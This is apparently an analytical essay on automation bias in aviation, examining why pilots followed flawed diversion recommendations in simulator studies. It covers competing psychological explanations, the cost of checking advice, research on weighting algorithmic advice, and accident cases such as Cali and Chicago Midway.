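Pilots in both the Texas and the Hamburg scenarios knew enough to see what was wrong with the computer's suggestion, but many did not use that knowledge. Researchers explain such lapses in four ways. The advice may replace the pilot's own search for information, draw attention away from the raw data, make the pilot reason backward from the proposed answer, or make the pilot feel less responsible. Any of these could explain why a pilot obeys a false fire warning. They are easier to tell apart when the missing factor does not appear on any display, because checking the screen more thoroughly would not reveal it.

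### Less searching

The idea that people rely on advice instead of searching for information themselves goes back to the 1996 definition of automation bias. If it is right, pilots who receive a recommendation would gather less information of every kind. They would ask fewer questions, open fewer pages and decide sooner, and they would miss problems whether or not the display shows them.

The engine shutdowns fit this explanation, but the Hamburg results mostly do not. Pilots with recommendations took about as long to decide as the others, and all of them looked for airports themselves.

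Pilots with AI may have missed traffic because they searched for more airports instead of more factors to compare. A pilot who asks which airport the company prefers, or looks for a familiar name, can list many airports without considering traffic. However, seven of the eight pilots without AI also came up with their own options, in much the same ways, and most of that group still thought of traffic. The way pilots searched for airports therefore does not explain the difference between the groups.

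### Less attention to raw data

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed the attention explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review that treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention. Their model works roughly like this:

1. Features of the aid, such as its reliability and how much of the task it takes over, combine with the person's attitudes and experience to produce a tendency to check less. Parasuraman and Manzey call this complacency potential.
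2. When other tasks compete for attention, the person looks at the raw data less often, or looks but takes in less.
3. The person then knows less about what is really happening, but this has no consequences as long as the aid is right.
4. Because nothing goes wrong, the person learns that checking was unnecessary and checks even less the next time.
5. When the aid is wrong, the person makes an omission or commission error. Noticing the failure lowers the person's trust and brings back some of the checking.

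Some of the best evidence for the second step comes from air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The simulation represented Free Flight, a concept in which pilots choose their own routes and controllers step in when aircraft get too close. A reliable aid improved controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

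The researchers also recorded eye movements. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. The eye-movement data are more informative than an error count because they show what the controllers were doing before they missed the conflict.

But people can also look at the right information and still miss a problem. In other experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review, researchers moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking, and they still overlooked failures. In a simulated control room, some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to refute it. The model therefore covers both where people look and how well they process what they see.

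A pilot heading for Hamburg had no radar picture of Hanover. The closest thing to raw traffic data was the message that Hamburg had closed, which every pilot received. Failing to think of the other flights is therefore more like reading the message and missing what it implied than like failing to check the data. The model can cover this if "attention" includes attention to a message's implications, but then an eye tracker can no longer test the model, and its explanation becomes hard to distinguish from one about reasoning.

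Some evidence also counts against a single cause for omission and commission errors. If both came from the same loss of attention, a measure that reduces one should usually reduce the other. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, teaching them about both errors reduced only commission errors.

### Reasoning backward from the answer

Forward reasoning means starting from the facts, forming options and then choosing among them, as FOR-DEC requires. Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to push pilots into backward reasoning instead. Applied to Hanover, the argument has five premises:

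1. A recommendation leads pilots to start from the recommended airport instead of the facts.
2. Pilots who start there look for an objection, and accept the airport if they find none.
3. The objections that come to mind are mostly those on the display.
4. The display shows nothing about traffic.
5. Pilots who start from the facts often think of traffic.

It follows that a recommendation makes pilots less likely to think of traffic and more likely to accept an airport that is filling up.

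#### Where pilots started

Recommendations clearly affected which airports pilots considered. After Hamburg closed, 11 of the 16 pilots who saw recommendations considered the first few airports on the list, compared with two of the 16 who saw none. By Fisher's one-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a thousand tries, so this result is much firmer than the difference in Hanover choices.

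Part of the gap may be due to sorting. The plain table listed the nearest airports first, and these had limited appeal when pilots wanted to land close to Hamburg. After the engine failure, when a nearby airport was more useful, five of the eight pilots without AI also considered the first few entries.

The counts show that pilots considered the recommended airports, but not that they started from them. All 16 pilots who received recommendations also found options of their own, and each could have done so before or after looking at the top of the list.

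#### How pilots tested the recommended airport

The evidence that pilots then only looked for objections to the recommendation is weaker. Zhang and colleagues classified pilots' strategies from what they said while thinking aloud. One strategy was to take the first airport on the list and look for reasons to reject it, which is a clear case of backward reasoning. Four of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations did this after the passenger's heart attack, but none was recorded doing it after Hamburg closed.

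Five of the eight pilots given recommendations compared several airports and ruled them out one by one, as did five of the eight pilots without AI. The recommendations changed which airports pilots compared but, judging by what they said aloud, not how they compared them. Pilots do not voice every thought, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the true counts could be higher, especially for less conscious ways of using the aid.

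The Texas pilots who rejected the western route because of turbulence also do not fit the argument as stated. They looked for objections to the alternative but never examined the computer's route as strictly. Something similar happened after Hamburg closed, when two pilots who were given only recommendations turned to a recommended airport because none of their own options satisfied them.

These pilots treated the recommendation as a default, to be chosen if every other option had a visible flaw. This mistake differs from failing to consider alternatives, and exploring more of them does not correct it. The display made the mistake more likely in the Hanover case because it showed a red mark for Berlin's runway but none for the main problem with Hanover.

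#### Which objections came to mind

The red marks, which swayed pilots who knew that the wet runways were harmless, are good evidence that displayed objections carry extra weight.

A pilot may also take a row without warnings to mean that an airport has no problems. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people in conversation often draw conclusions from what the other side leaves unsaid. Their subject is chatbots, but pilots could just as easily do the same with a display.

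Still, pilots can think of traffic without a column for it. The plain table also lacked one, yet most of the pilots who used it mentioned traffic, as did some who had considered the recommended airports. Displaying some objections can keep pilots from thinking of others, but it does not always do so.

#### What pilots would have thought of otherwise

The premise that the display showed nothing about traffic holds for the Hamburg study because the display was designed that way. The last premise, that pilots who start from the facts often think of traffic, rests mainly on the eight pilots who flew without AI. The Texas debriefings give it some support, since pilots who had followed the automatic suggestion could see that it was poor when asked about it, without needing new knowledge.

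A weaker version of the argument therefore fits the evidence better. A recommendation makes one airport the default, and pilots count visible flaws against the alternatives. They do not count a hidden flaw against the default unless they think to ask about it. Unlike the original, this version accounts for pilots who explored alternatives and still accepted bad advice. However, it was proposed after the results were known, so it needs a test on new pilots.

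### Handing over responsibility

People who feel that the computer is responsible for part of a task may stop doing that part themselves. The main evidence is Skitka's finding that students who felt this way about the monitor made more omission and commission errors. But the belief that the monitor made responses more accurate correlated just as strongly with omission errors and almost as strongly with commission errors. With only 39 students, we cannot tell from the correlations which belief mattered. Skitka also asked about these beliefs after the session, when students who had relied on the monitor may have inferred from their own behaviour that they had given it some of the responsibility.

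Skitka's follow-up adds less direct evidence. Some students worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the gauges and the map. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the monitor failed to announce, or about 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss only about 10 percent of the events, yet having a second person made no significant difference.

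Perhaps each student left some of the watching to the other. Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. However, Skitka had also given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems, so they may simply have been busy.

It seems unlikely that pilots knowingly left traffic to the aid, since Zhang and colleagues had told them that it considered only what was in the table. They could instead have handed over the whole choice without thinking about which factors went with it. Ibrahim and colleagues write that overreliance usually arises without people intending to offload responsibility, and they define it by what people do, not by how they feel. Shifted responsibility might still play a part, but pilots would not necessarily notice it or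 report it in an interview.

A recommendation from a person may have the same effect. One pilot in the Hamburg study compared the aid to a captain who announces a favourite airport before asking for the first officer's opinion. The first officer will probably agree, so the crew loses a second judgement.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two safety researchers, object to this style of explanation in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Their main example is complacency, a concept that sounds scientific but works like an everyday label. An investigator might say that a pilot who missed a drift in altitude was complacent, but cite only the missed drift as evidence. The label then renames the error without adding a cause.

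They also object that no observation could prove such a concept wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust as concepts backed by a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and can model them on a computer. Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that these concepts are distinct from performance, which would avoid the circular reasoning. For example, someone can have a high workload and perform well, so an observer does not have to infer the workload from the mistakes.

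Complacency needs a separate defence because it is not one of those three concepts. The controller study provides one, since researchers can count how often a controller looks at the radar without knowing whether the controller caught the conflict. The two measures could have been unrelated, so the claim that reduced monitoring leads to missed conflicts was testable.

The defence gets weaker when complacency covers both people who look too little and people who look often enough but fail to notice, because no pattern of eye movements could then contradict the explanation. To test it, researchers would need to measure separately how deeply people process what they see, before learning who made the error.

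In the Hanover case, Dekker and Hollnagel are largely right. The aircraft had no automated traffic monitor, so there is no rate of monitoring to measure, and calling the pilots complacent would add nothing. Backward reasoning could become an equally empty label if researchers inferred it from the choice of Hanover. Zhang and colleagues did better by recording pilots' strategies as they spoke, and those records reveal the weak points in the explanation.

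Dekker and Hollnagel have since widened their criticism. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, distinguishes models that measure one person's thinking against a norm from models of how people and technology make sense of a situation together. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise the habit of treating people as components of a work system. For Hamburg, this approach would direct attention to the company's stated preferences, Hanover's usual role as an alternate and the red marks at Berlin, all of which made Hanover look sensible. Considering these influences is a useful corrective to blaming the pilot, but an explanation based on them still has to account for why the groups chose differently.

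### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start by recording every page a pilot opens and every question the pilot asks. If advice replaces search, pilots with recommendations should ask controllers and dispatchers fewer questions, and this drop should explain most of the cases in which they miss traffic. If they ask as many questions but only about fuel and runways, the cause must be what they think to ask. Eye tracking could also test attention if some version of the display included a clue about traffic, such as a notice of limited parking at Hanover.

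Varying when pilots see the recommendation would better distinguish these explanations. Suppose pilots must list everything that matters to the diversion before they see any recommendation, and only half of them know that one is coming. None of them can reason backward from a recommendation they have not seen, so if those who expect one write shorter lists and leave out traffic more often, shifted responsibility is the better explanation. If both groups' lists are equally good, but other pilots who see the recommendation straight away overlook traffic, that would favour backward reasoning or the idea of a default.

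Researchers could separate those two patterns by counting the objections that pilots raise against each airport while thinking aloud. A pilot who reasons backward in the plain sense mainly looks for problems with Hanover, while one who treats Hanover as the default finds problems with Berlin and Düsseldorf and barely examines Hanover. Existing recordings from the Hamburg study might be enough for a first attempt.

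Finally, a colleague, rather than the software, could propose Hanover while the screen shows the same table. If pilots then forget to consider traffic just as often, the cause is the early proposal, and theories about trust in machines would explain little more.

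## When following the system is reasonable

Suppose a decision aid recommends the right airport in 99 of every 100 diversions. A crew that also has to fly the aircraft, talk to the controller and brief the cabin could argue that it should accept the recommendation and spend its limited attention on those tasks. An aid can improve overall performance even if it sometimes misleads people, as Skitka's automated monitor did. If the argument holds for diversions, a crew that follows a bad recommendation may have been unlucky rather than careless.

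### How often an ideal observer would check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that reliance is a fault only if the operator checks less often than an ideal observer, who divides attention in the best possible way. Even that observer misses some events, because no one can look at several instruments at once. Moray and Inagaki objected to calling operators complacent for failing to detect a signal, because such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

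For example, suppose a warning light stays on for ten seconds, and a pilot has so much else to do that the best plan is to glance at it every 20 seconds. A pilot who follows that plan perfectly will miss about half the warnings.

By this standard, missing 41 percent of the unannounced events does not show that Skitka's students checked too little. But an ideal observer would skip a check only to do something more useful. Students with the monitor followed the moving target no better than those without it, so if they looked at the gauges less often, they gained no visible benefit from doing so.

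It is hard to work out what the ideal observer would do. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson assigned costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. In their model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising, since one would expect a more reliable system to need fewer checks, and it suggests that the ideal depends heavily on how a researcher sets the costs. Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it inefficiently, but became more efficient over time. They took this as evidence against complacency, which should have made monitoring worse as the automation continued to perform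 well.

The standard for judging a diversion decision is whether an ideal decision-maker who knew what the crew knew would have made one more enquiry before accepting the recommendation. The crew makes one choice rather than checking an instrument hundreds of times, so there is no rate of checking to compare with the ideal.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $q$ the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and $L$ the loss from following a wrong recommendation. If the check always reveals the error and leaves time to act on it, it is worth making when

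$$c < qL$$

Suppose a radio call about traffic takes the crew one minute, and flying to a full airport takes 30 minutes longer than flying to the next-best one. (All figures in this example are invented.) The call is worthwhile if the chance that the aid is wrong is above one in 30, or about 3.3 percent. If the aid is wrong 1 percent of the time, the call saves an average of only 0.3 minutes, so the busy crew is right to skip it.

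The loss could be far greater than half an hour, because an aircraft in a long queue may run low on fuel. If the crew considers that outcome as bad as losing 150 minutes, the call saves 1.5 minutes on average, and the crew should make it on every diversion. But traffic is only one of many things an aid may leave out. If there were 40 such factors and each took a minute to check, the crew would need 40 minutes, twice as long as the slowest crews took to decide in the DLR simulator work that Niermann and colleagues cite. So a crew has to choose what to check, however serious the possible consequences.

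Whether a check is practical also depends on how much time the crew has. A crew has only seconds to respond to TCAS, too little time for an enquiry. The pilots bound for Hamburg had about an hour, and a call would have taken little of it.

Crews can also get the comparison wrong in different ways. In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two more specific ideas, how people perceive risk and how much risk they tolerate. Better information would help a crew that skips the call because it underestimates $q$, but not one that skips it because it expects a queue and is willing to wait.

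### When 99 percent overall means 50 percent

The busy crew's argument is based on the aid's overall success rate. That rate is misleading if the factor the aid does not model depends on the event that caused the diversion.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 diversions follow the closure of the destination, and that in 10 of those 20 the recommended alternate is full. The aid makes no other errors. It is then right in 990 of the 1,000 diversions, or 99 percent, but in only 10 of the 20 that follow a closure, or 50 percent. The overall chance of error is an average over both kinds of diversion:

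$$P(\text{wrong}) = 0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.01$$

A crew whose destination has just closed knows that it is in the group of 20. It should use 50 percent as the chance of error, and at that rate a one-minute call saves an average of 15 minutes. For the other 980 crews the aid is always right, so a call about traffic gains them nothing. Following the aid because it is usually right is therefore reasonable for those 980 crews, but not for crews in a situation like the one at Hamburg.

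The closure rate might also get worse as more crews use the aid. If every crew bound for Hamburg uses the same software, it may send them all to Hanover and help fill the airport. The software's past record, from when fewer crews used it, would then make it look better than it is.

Pilots are unlikely to discover the problem from their own diversions. A pilot who flew 20 diversions with this aid would have an 82 percent chance of never seeing it fail, and half of the pilots in the Hamburg study had flown at most one. The two earlier scenarios in that study gave pilots almost no information about how the aid would perform after a closure. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, point out that reliability can vary with context and that researchers do not yet know how people keep track of it.

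Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes this mismatch with two terms. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the automation can do, and has good resolution if it distinguishes between levels of capability. A crew that trusts the aid to be right 99 percent of the time is well calibrated on average, but its trust has poor resolution if it stays at 99 percent after a closure.

An experiment with pilots supports the distinction. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its confidence, updated throughout the flight. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and were more likely to reverse their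 first response when that response was not working.

This is good evidence that pilots can use information about reliability case by case. But a confidence figure reflects only what the system can calculate. A diversion aid without traffic data could show high confidence in Hanover because fuel, weather and runway all looked fine. That figure would make a crew less likely to call.

### Combining advice with information the aid lacks

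After a closure, the crew knows something that the aid's calculation does not include. Researchers call this knowledge private information and the missing factors "unobservables". Most research on how people combine such information with an algorithm's advice comes from outside aviation.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average. If $h$ is a person's own prediction and $a$ is the algorithm's, the final answer is

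$$y = wh + (1 - w)a$$

The weight $w$ stays roughly the same whether or not the person has useful information that the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose an aid predicts a 10-minute delay at Hanover, and a pilot averages that prediction with their own estimate. After Hamburg closes, the pilot expects 40 minutes and settles on 25, which is too low if the pilot is right. On a quiet day, the pilot guesses 20 minutes for no particular reason and settles on 15, which is worse than the aid's prediction if the aid is right. Equal weighting makes the pilot rely on the aid too much in the first case and too little in the second.

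Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this online by asking people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Constant weighting increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, they showed participants which features the algorithm used but not how it combined them, and error fell by 25 percent. In a third, they encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, and error fell by 34 percent.

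Jones and colleagues (2006) recommend much the same approach, which they call "divide and conquer", in *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice*. A person should leave everything in the model to the model and concentrate entirely on what it lacks. In their first study, people also gave weight to information the model had already used, which made their judgements worse. A second study found that instruction combined with a software feature could move people towards the better strategy. Knowledge alone may not be enough, since Jones and Brown found in *The division of labor between human and computer* that people with the knowledge the strategy required were no more likely to use it.

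When people judge facts that an algorithm has already used, their inconsistency makes the forecast less accurate. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for their private information. It predicts that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate results, and that the advantage grows with the random error people make in processing the facts the algorithm already has. The advantage shrinks if they also use their private information inconsistently. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

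Crews should be careful about adopting divide and conquer in full. It depends on the model handling its own factors well, but the aid in the Hamburg study treated Berlin's slightly wet runway as a bigger drawback than pilots did. A crew that stopped examining modelled factors would also miss a mistyped weight or a faulty fuel reading. Crews would do better to remember that they learn less from looking at the table again than from asking about something outside it.

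### Does it help to tell people what is missing?

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested whether reminding people of factors a model leaves out improves their decisions. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict house prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight features of each house, but the model had no data on three of them: the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating.

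One group received no reminder. Another learned at the start which three features were missing, and a third also saw a reminder with every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price after each prediction, and then predicted the prices of another 12.

Participants with more experience of browsing for homes had tended to rely on their own judgment, but repeated reminders led them to base their predictions more on a combination of the model and the missing features. Accuracy did not improve significantly. The initial reminder alone increased error among less experienced participants, perhaps because they knew that something was missing but not how much to adjust for it.

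Reminders had little room to help, because people in every group beat the model by an average of about $17,800 per house. The missing features were on the screen, and feedback during practice showed how much they mattered. But pilots could not see the traffic at Hanover on their screen, and they had no practice with closures. The house experiment is therefore better evidence of how people use a missing factor they can see than of whether they will think of one they cannot. The same difference may explain why transparency helped in the demand experiments but apparently not at Hamburg, where pilots also knew which factors the AI used.

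A crew's own knowledge may not always improve on the aid's advice. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that selects which facts to show a person, proves a guarantee for a "sophisticated" user, who interprets the selection correctly. The best design for such a user with no private information also gives the best worst-case result when the designer doesn't know what else the user knows. The guarantee doesn't hold for a "naive" user, whose extra knowledge may combine badly with what the software shows. A pilot who takes a row without warnings to mean an airport without problems is closer to the naive user.

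### Rejecting good advice

Underreliance, the opposite error, is rejecting or discounting an aid's advice when following it would lead to a better decision. Lee and See use the related term "disuse" for rejecting what automation can do, as when paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers. In aviation this error can be fatal, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb.

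The invented closure example shows how underreliance compares with overreliance. Suppose that avoiding the recommended airport when it has room adds 10 minutes of flying, and that a call always produces a correct answer. The table shows how much time pilots would lose under each of five policies over the 1,000 diversions, compared with the best choice on each flight.

| Policy | Minutes lost |
|---|---:|
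| Always follow the recommendation | 300 |
| Call on every diversion | 1,000 |
| Call only after a closure | 20 |
| Avoid the recommended airport after a closure, without calling | 100 |
| Always avoid the recommended airport | 9,900 |

Always avoiding the recommended airport loses 33 times as much time as always following the recommendation. Even calling on every diversion loses more time than never calling, because in 980 of the calls there is no problem to find. But the ranking of these policies depends on how often controllers know about the crowding. If they know about it in only half of the cases where the airport is full, and crews otherwise follow the recommendation, calling after a closure loses 170 minutes. Crews would then lose less time by avoiding the recommended airport after every closure without calling.

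People do underrely on good advice. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. If a pilot and an aid both favour Hanover because of its weather, the aid's agreement gives the pilot no additional reason to choose it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

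Studies disagree on whether people generally prefer human or automated advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite research in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. Other studies found that people turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. But in some experiments, attributing an argument to an "expert system" instead of a person made people more likely to agree with it, even after they had seen the system err.

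Losing trust in an aid after an error makes sense only if the error is informative about the next case. A crew that lands at a crowded Hanover on the aid's advice has learned to be careful with that advice after closures. If the crew also stops using the aid for engine failures, it gives up good advice because of a problem that does not arise there. One of the experienced participants in Holstein and colleagues' study overgeneralized in a similar way, dismissing the model's predictions as no help at all, partly because the model was missing information.

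*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they must decide quickly and when the algorithms do better than people on average. Both are sensible reasons for a pilot to rely on an aid for ordinary diversions, but neither accounts for anything unusual about the current one.

### What a crew needs to know to check selectively

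To make the call only when it is worthwhile, a crew has to know what the aid leaves out and which events make the omission matter. The Hamburg pilots had most of this information, but many did not connect the aid's limits with the closure.

Crews and airlines cannot easily learn the connection by counting failures. If 0.2 to 0.3 percent of flights divert, it takes about 330,000 to 500,000 flights to produce 1,000 diversions. At the invented rate of 20 closures per 1,000 diversions, an airline with 500 flights a day would take about two to three years to record 20 closures. If the software changed during that time, the figures would be out of date.

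A crew can instead ask whether the event that forced the diversion also affects something the aid does not model. When a destination closes, many aircraft divert to the same few airports, and an aid may not account for the congestion. A passenger's heart attack does not divert other aircraft, but it makes the distance from the airport to a hospital important, and an aid may leave that out too.

The crew also needs to know who can answer its question, how long the answer will take and how far to trust it. A controller's answer of "no delay at the moment" is weaker evidence than usual just after a closure, when other crews are still choosing an airport. The crew must know most of this before the flight. The pilots who discussed the Frankfurt mock-ups did not want to work out during an emergency how far to trust a system.

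## What accident and incident investigations show

Accident reports describe what crews did when lives were at stake, which a simulator study cannot do. But investigators work backwards from a known outcome and have no comparison group. The table applies the four-part test for whether a crew overlooked a factor the system did not model to four episodes. None clearly passes every part, though the accident near Cali comes close.

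| Episode and factor | Did it matter? | Did the aid lack it? | Could the crew have known? | Would they have considered it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cali, 1995: terrain near the route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Chicago Midway, 2005: reverse thrust on landing | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Madrid to Valencia, 2012: traffic at the alternate | Yes | No known aid | Partly | Not applicable |
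| US National Route Program, from 1995: congestion (dispatchers) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably not |

### A route display without terrain

American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain on the night of 20 December 1995 while descending towards Cali in Colombia. Four of the 163 people on board survived. According to Aeronautica Civil's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, American Airlines Flight 965* (1996), the official Colombian report, the captain took a clearance to Cali as permission to fly there directly and entered a direct route in the flight management system, which then removed every waypoint along the way from the display, including the Tulua radio beacon, where the approach began. The crew also accepted an offer to land straight in from the north, which left little time to prepare. They flew past Tulua without noticing.

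One of the pilots then selected a beacon by the letter "R", which the approach chart used for Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The database held Rozo only under its full name, so the first "R" on the computer's list was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 132 miles from Cali. The aircraft turned east for about a minute, still descending. When the crew turned back towards the runway, a mountain was in the way.

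The display showed the planned route as a magenta line accurate enough for pilots to use as their main means of navigation, but it did not show terrain. The crew had other sources of information about the mountains. The flight plan warned that "critical terrain exists during the descent", the chart marked the high points, and the captain had flown to Cali 13 times before. The case therefore meets the first three parts of the test.

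The fourth is harder to judge. Aeronautica Civil argued that pilots who rely only on such displays can, over time, lose track of how close the terrain is. But it also gave other reasons why this crew might have lost track. It was dark, the first officer had never been to Cali and relied on the captain, and the airline did not list Cali among the airports that required special training. A crew in an older cockpit would have faced the same darkness and rush, but it would have had to navigate from the chart, where it might have noticed the high points.

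In its official findings, Aeronautica Civil put little weight on the lack of terrain on the display. It named the crew's poor planning, "inadequate use of automation" and failure to abandon the approach among the probable causes. The contributing factors listed in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* include the deleted waypoints and the mismatch between the names in the database and on the charts, but not the lack of terrain.

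Cali also differs from Hanover in that the crew chose the route without a recommendation from the software, and the aircraft flew it. The turn towards Romeo came from a wrong entry, much like a mistyped weight in a landing-distance calculator. A terrain display might have helped the crew catch the mistake in time, but the lack of one did not cause it.

### A landing-distance calculator with hidden assumptions

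Southwest Airlines pilots used a laptop to calculate whether they could stop on a given runway. On the evening of 8 December 2005, the crew of Flight 1248, a Boeing 737-700, waited in a holding pattern while snowploughs cleared the runway at Chicago's Midway Airport. Pilots who had just landed reported good or fair wheel braking on the first half of the runway and poor braking on the second. The laptop could not accept a mixed report, so the first officer entered "fair" and "poor" separately. It calculated that the aircraft would stop 560 feet before the end of the runway with fair braking and 40 feet before it with poor braking.

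Southwest Airlines Flight 1248 ran off the end of the runway after landing, broke through the airport fence and hit a car on the road outside, killing a child. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), the figures on the laptop depended on two assumptions that the crew did not know about and the screen did not show.

The aircraft had a tailwind of 8 knots, but Southwest did not allow landings on a runway with poor braking if the tailwind exceeded 5 knots. When the tailwind was above that limit, the laptop displayed the actual wind, highlighted in red, but calculated the stopping margin for 5 knots. Calculating for 8 knots would have reduced the margin by 300 feet and put the stopping point 260 feet beyond the end of the runway.

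The other assumption was that the pilots would use reverse thrust, which redirects engine air forwards to slow the aircraft. The laptop's calculation included reverse thrust for the 737-700 but not for Southwest's other 737 models. The crew thought it was left out for all models, so they expected reverse thrust to leave them several hundred feet more runway than the screen showed. NTSB chairman Rosenker wrote in *Margins of Safety* that without reverse thrust in the calculation, the laptop would have indicated that a safe landing was not possible.

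Neither factor passes the second part of the test, because the calculation included both, although it handled the wind badly. The crew thought the software left out reverse thrust when it was already included, so they counted its benefit twice. This is a practical problem for the "divide and conquer" approach, because the crew tried to add only what the model lacked but were wrong about what that was.

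The laptop's calculation of stopping distance did not allow for a delay in using reverse thrust. The captain had trouble moving the levers, and the first officer did not begin to deploy the reversers until about 15 seconds after touchdown. The NTSB named this delay as the probable cause and attributed it to the distraction of an automatic braking system that neither pilot had used before. The crew's inexperience with the system gave them some reason to expect difficulties, but nobody can tell whether they would have allowed for a delay if they had worked out the distance from paper tables.

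The laptop's 40-foot margin worried the crew, and they agreed to divert to Kansas City or St. Louis if braking was poor along the whole runway. Southwest's policy was stricter and required crews to use the worse part of a mixed braking report. Under that rule, they should have diverted with that tailwind. The pilots did not know about the policy, and other Southwest crews who landed that evening apparently did not know about it or did not follow it.

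### Crowded alternates without a decision aid

Thunderstorms around Madrid on 26 July 2012 created a situation more like the one at Hanover. Three Ryanair flights, from Stockholm, London and Palma, diverted to Valencia and made emergency landings there because they were low on fuel, according to The Irish Times' *Ryanair 'had enough fuel' for diversions*. AIN's *Ireland Clears Ryanair after Unsafe Fueling Probe* (2012) reports that one captain said the controller in Valencia seemed overwhelmed by diverted traffic. Another crew had planned to hold east of Madrid to be closer to Valencia if it had to divert, which would save fuel on the way but would not shorten any queue to land there.

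The Irish Aviation Authority (2015), which oversees Ryanair, maintained that all three aircraft had carried more fuel than their flight plans required, and that the crews were right to divert and declare an emergency. It had also asked the airline to review its fuel policy for busy airports in bad weather. The episode is good evidence that traffic at an alternate can matter even when crews follow the rules. But nothing indicates that a decision aid influenced the choice of Valencia, so the episode is not an example of the failure defined here.

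Spanish investigators were more critical of a Ryanair crew that reached Valencia short of fuel in May 2010. After two failed approaches to Alicante in gusty winds, the crew diverted and declared an emergency. The investigators blamed, among other things, the crew's decision to make a second approach and its choice of alternate, in a finding quoted in AeroInside's *Ryanair B738 at Alicante and Valencia on May 14th 2010, fuel emergency* (2013). AIN (2013) noted the similarity to the later diversions from Madrid.

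The Spanish investigators also warned that controllers might not cope if bad weather or a closed runway sent them several aircraft with minimum fuel at once, according to The Independent's *Safety warning as budget airlines such as Ryanair cut fuel levels* (2013). The newspaper later added a clarification to the article. A controller handling several such aircraft may have little time to tell each crew how long it will wait, so crews may learn least about congestion from a radio call when congestion is worst.

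A fire at an electrical substation caused a much larger diversion on 21 March 2025. It closed London's Heathrow Airport for most of the day, when about 120 aircraft were already on their way there. As at Hamburg, traffic at the alternates mattered to all of them. But the number of diverted aircraft does not show how any crew chose its airport, or whether software played a part.

### Dispatchers without information on congestion

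Planners on the ground have also used software that left out traffic. Traffic managers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to decide which routes airlines could fly. From 1992, airlines could request a different route. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year, and the FAA approved 75 percent of them. From 1995, the expanded National Route Program let airlines file the routes they preferred, within certain limits, without asking first.

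The change gave dispatchers more freedom but took away a source of information. When they had to ask permission, they learned from the traffic managers where congestion was likely. Smith, Billings and colleagues point out in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Work in the National Airspace System* that the new rules removed the need for these conversations. One dispatcher compared planning under the new program to "shooting ducks in the dark".

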